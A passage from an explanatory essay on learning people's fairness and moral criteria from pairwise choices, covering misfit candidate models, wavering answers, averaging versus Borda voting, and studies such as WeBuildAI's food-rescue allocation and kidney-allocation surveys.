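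Each of those 12 answers multiplies the odds of demographic parity by four, and each of the other eight divides them by four. Together they multiply the odds by 4⁴ = 256, so a method that started with even odds ends up assigning demographic parity a probability of 99.6%. After 50 questions with the same 60–40 split, the odds exceed a million to one. But demographic parity matches only 60% of the answers, and someone who held it would have matched it on about 80%.

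*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) explains what happens when no Bradley-Terry model matches people's preferences. Fitting then finds the model closest to the observed preferences, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. More data of the same kind makes the estimate of that model more precise, but doesn't bring it closer to how people judge.

There is good evidence that people's moral judgments often lie outside the usual candidate sets. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney. Ten used thresholds or treated a feature in some other way that a simple weight can't represent. Some dropped features before comparing the patients, and others awarded points for favorable features. Four changed their opinions during the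 interview, and six were unsure of some judgments. The researchers conclude that linear models with stable preferences don't accurately capture how people make these decisions.

Simple models can still predict many of those decisions. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) tested models based on how people say they decide, using kidney-allocation choices from two studies with 15 and 40 participants. These models were at least as accurate as all the alternatives, including logistic models and decision trees. That is a reason to prefer them as descriptions of how people think, but it doesn't show that the simpler models predicted badly.

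A wrong description matters most when a developer applies it to new cases. Suppose someone thinks that all patients who would gain 10 years or more are equally deserving. A weight on years gained may predict that person's choices well when one patient would gain 5 years and the other 15. But it will also favor a patient who would gain 25 years over one who would gain 15, although the person considers them equally deserving.

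### Wavering that looks like indifference

Under the logistic response model, a person who chooses the defendant with the shorter record 95% of the time has a weight of 2.9 on that difference. Suppose the person cares just as much about a difference in age, but the questions about age come at the end of the survey, when the person is tired and gives the opposite of the intended answer one time in ten. They then choose the younger defendant only 86% of the time, which gives a weight of 1.8. The researcher will conclude that record matters about 1.6 times as much as age.

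A change of mind can distort the learned criterion more than an accidental wrong answer. If someone firmly favors younger defendants for ten questions, then reconsiders and firmly favors older ones for the next ten, their average preference is zero. A model fitted to all 20 answers will represent the person as indifferent to age.

Some people who change their answers are indifferent between the options. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person may consistently regard two patients as equal and choose a different one each day. That person's criterion hasn't changed, so a model that recorded a tie would be correct. The choice still matters to the patients, so someone has to decide how to handle ties.

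Wavering is even harder to interpret when researchers pool answers without recording who gave them. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous choices between two options reveal the average answer but can't separate the sources of disagreement behind it. If half the answers favor each option, the group could consist of people who can't decide or of two camps that never waver.

### Averages that nobody holds

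Suppose half of a lender's applicants care only about the gap in approval rates (w = 1) and the other half care only about the gap in wrongful refusals (w = 0). The average w is 0.5, which describes none of them. The single set of weights for everyone who rated the kidney-offer tool could hide a split like this.

An average can still be a reasonable compromise. If one model has only a 20-point approval gap, another has only a 20-point refusal gap, and a third has 9 points of each, a weight of 0.5 selects the third. Each camp ranks that model second, and both might accept it. But telling them that this is what people think is fair would be misleading. If the third model had 11 points of each instead, the average would rank it last. The other two would tie, and a small change in the size of either camp would determine which of them won.

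Averaging can also leave a minority with no influence on the ranking. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) consider a group that must rank people by a weighted sum of features. If 60% of the group put a weight of 1 on being older and 40% put −1, the average is 0.2. Since only the order counts, a weight of 0.2 ranks people exactly as the majority would, and the minority loses every comparison.

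### Training on the wrong criterion

A developer may not notice any of these errors, because a wrong criterion usually works well on cases like the ones in the survey. Suppose the fitted criterion uses only the charge, although people cared only about the record. In 950 of 1,000 new pairs of defendants, as in the typical survey pair, the defendant with the longer record also faces the more serious charge. The criterion is right about all of these pairs and wrong about the other 50. It is 95% accurate, but every mistake favors the defendant with the longer record and the less serious charge.

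Training can make such mistakes more common because the algorithm searches for the model that scores best under the criterion. Suppose the false-positive gaps of the models in a survey never differed by more than two points, so the fitted criterion gives that gap no weight. A developer then compares one model with a 5-point approval gap and a 3-point false-positive gap to another with a 4-point approval gap and a 30-point false-positive gap. The criterion scores the second model higher, even though respondents never had a chance to object to a 30-point gap.

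*ResponseRank* (2025), which is about learning from people's comparisons of AI responses, explains that, in general, comparisons between two items are meaningful only if similar questions have connected the items or their features. If people compare pieces of code with each other but never with anything else, their answers give no basis for comparing code with other kinds of response. Similarly, a respondent who has seen only small gaps has said very little about large ones.

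### Designing better questions

The most direct way to resolve an ambiguous result is to ask questions on which the remaining candidate criteria give different answers, as Srivastava's team did. Keswani and colleagues found in simulations that this often helps when people's judgments are stable and the set of candidates is roughly right. A researcher can't know in advance whether both conditions hold, so it makes sense to include some random questions too. These add little work, and the researcher can also use them to test the result.

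Keswani's team suggests two further adjustments. If people need time to settle on a view, the program could ignore their first answers or give them less weight. It could also consider a wider range of criteria, including if-then rules and combinations of features. They leave the difficult part, choosing questions efficiently with this larger set of criteria, to future work.

A method also needs a way to detect that none of its candidates fits. In the example with 12 answers out of 20 for demographic parity, we could add a third candidate, random answering, which gives each answer a 50% chance. With equal starting probabilities, demographic parity would end up at 16% instead of 99.6%, and random answering at 84%. The respondent wasn't answering at random, but the researcher would know not to trust either criterion. Srivastava's second run shows the need for such a check, since it matched many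 people to definitions they didn't hold.

The coin flip can't detect every outside criterion. If ignoring race had given the same answers as demographic parity on 16 of the 20 questions, the respondent would have looked like a believer in demographic parity. Letting people explain their answers or write their own criteria, as Luo's participants did, could reveal the difference.

Researchers can repeat some questions to measure how often people change their answers, instead of assuming a rate as in the four-model example. Boerstler's team used a tenth of the questions for this in their first study and a fifth in their second. Their results suggest repeating close calls, since people almost never change their answers to obvious questions. They consider a single session adequate when preferences are clear or when 80% to 90% stability is good enough, but not for a decision as serious as who gets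 a kidney.

### Testing the fitted criterion

A researcher can also set some questions aside and check whether the fitted criterion predicts people's answers to them. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, did this with people connected to 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that sends donated surplus food to organizations such as food pantries. Each participant compared pairs of organizations that could receive a donation, and a program fitted weights to the choices. Most participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand.

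The researchers then compared the predictions of the fitted weights and the handwritten rules with the participants' answers to 50 new questions. For the 14 people with complete results, the weights predicted an average of 83% of answers and the rules 78%. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), an earlier paper that mentions the project, gave a figure of roughly 90%. The weights failed for some participants. For one, they predicted only 56% of answers, barely better than chance, while that person's own rule predicted 80%. Only the test on new questions distinguished those weights from the good ones.

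Even a perfect criterion won't predict every answer if people waver, so repeating items is useful here too, because it helps estimate the highest score a criterion could reach. The new questions should also include unusual cases. In the example with 950 typical pairs of defendants and 50 unusual ones, the wrong criterion would have scored perfectly on a test that used only typical pairs.

When several criteria pass, reporting all of them is more honest. Boerstler's team compared each person's best model with others that were 4% to 6% less accurate. The two had nearly the same support but gave opposite recommendations on 2% to 10% of pairs. An auditor who knew only that w lay between 1/3 and 2/3 could report whether one loan model was fairer than another for every value in that range or whether the verdict depended on w. If the auditor reported only w = 0.5, readers couldn't tell which was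 true.

### Voting instead of averaging

Lee and colleagues had 23 models, one for each participant, vote on every donation instead of averaging the participants' weights. Each model ranks all the organizations that could receive the food. Under the Borda rule, an organization gets no points from a model that ranks it last, one point for second-to-last place, and so on. If one model ranks three organizations a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, then b wins with three points, ahead of a with two and c with one.

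The participants thought some groups should count for more than others, and on average they gave 46% of the votes to the nonprofit's staff, 24% to recipient organizations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The people who would eat the food had no models of their own. The researchers explain that these clients rarely know where the food comes from, and that staff at the recipient organizations could speak for them.

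The researchers ran the system on 1,760 past donations. Inequality was 42, compared with 68 under the nonprofit's human dispatchers, on a scale from 0 (every organization receives the same number of donations) to 100 (one receives them all). The system also sent more food to poorer areas and shortened the median trip from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

These results show that a system built from people's judgments can improve on what dispatchers were doing, but not that voting works better than averaging. Baharav and colleagues compared the two using weights from the food-rescue project, from a study of kidney allocation, and from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. On the original data, averaging and voting were about equally good at giving everyone a proportional say, because people mostly agreed.

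The methods diverged when the researchers kept only the two features on which people differed most. In the kidney data, averaging gave the worst-served person 0.3 times the agreement proportional to their share of the group. The Borda rule gave them 11 times that amount. But when the researchers selected small groups with sharply opposed views, the Borda rule often fell short of a proportional share too. A modified version did much better by reducing a voter's influence whenever they got their way.

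Baharav's team also offers an alternative for groups that want one fixed set of weights. Their "angular mean" treats each person's weights as a direction and minimizes the average squared angle to everyone's weights. If the features are independent and vary equally in every direction, how often two people disagree is proportional to the angle between their weights, as in the cancer-screening test. With camps of 60% and 40% pointing in opposite directions, the angular mean lies 72° from the majority and 108° from the minority. Its decisions therefore match the majority's 60% of the time and the minority's 40%, in proportion to their numbers.

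Proportional agreement can depend on a feature that both camps consider irrelevant. If the camps disagree only about whether to favor older or younger people, a direction between them has to involve some other feature. At 72°, the weight on age is 0.31 and the weight on the other feature is 0.95. A rule that ranked applicants mainly by house number, for example, would give people proportional agreement. This is an extreme case, but it shows that a rule can agree with people's rankings without respecting their reasons.

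Voting on each decision avoids inventing such weights, but it leaves no single rule that an applicant could read. It also doesn't correct the individual models, whose errors would produce votes for the wrong outcomes. Close votes also need care. In one of Boerstler's repeated pairs, 52.9% of all answers favored the first patient, which is effectively a tie because there were 52 participants and their own choices changed 14% of the time.

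### Showing people what their answers imply

Before using the models to vote, Lee's team asked 15 participants to choose between their fitted weights and the rule they had written themselves. The researchers showed both as graphs, without saying which was which, and went through every test question on which the two differed from each other or from the participant's answer.

Ten people chose the fitted weights and five chose their own rule. Four of those five thought their own rule better captured what mattered to them and left out what didn't. In some cases, the program had learned something they disagreed with, such as giving steadily more weight to larger organizations. The fifth, who worked for a recipient organization, thought policy should follow from principles and not from a series of individual cases. He chose his handwritten rule even though it predicted only 76% of his answers and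 the fitted weights predicted 90%, so selecting the more accurate predictor would have gone against his choice.

Going back and forth between comparisons and rules also changed people's views. One volunteer had sometimes favored small organizations and sometimes large ones, but decided while writing a rule that size shouldn't matter. A staff member favored poorer areas when writing rules but paid more attention to travel time when comparing organizations, because the comparisons reminded her of her daily work. She found her rules more idealistic but chose the approach from her comparisons because she thought travel time mattered more in practice.

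This doesn't prove that people chose the right criterion, because many had built the fitted model last, so it may just have reflected their most recent thinking, and no comparison group chose without seeing the examples. But participants could at least reject a rule they had never meant to endorse. A lender could give applicants the same chance by showing them which loan decisions would change under each criterion that still fits their answers, and asking about those decisions before training a model.
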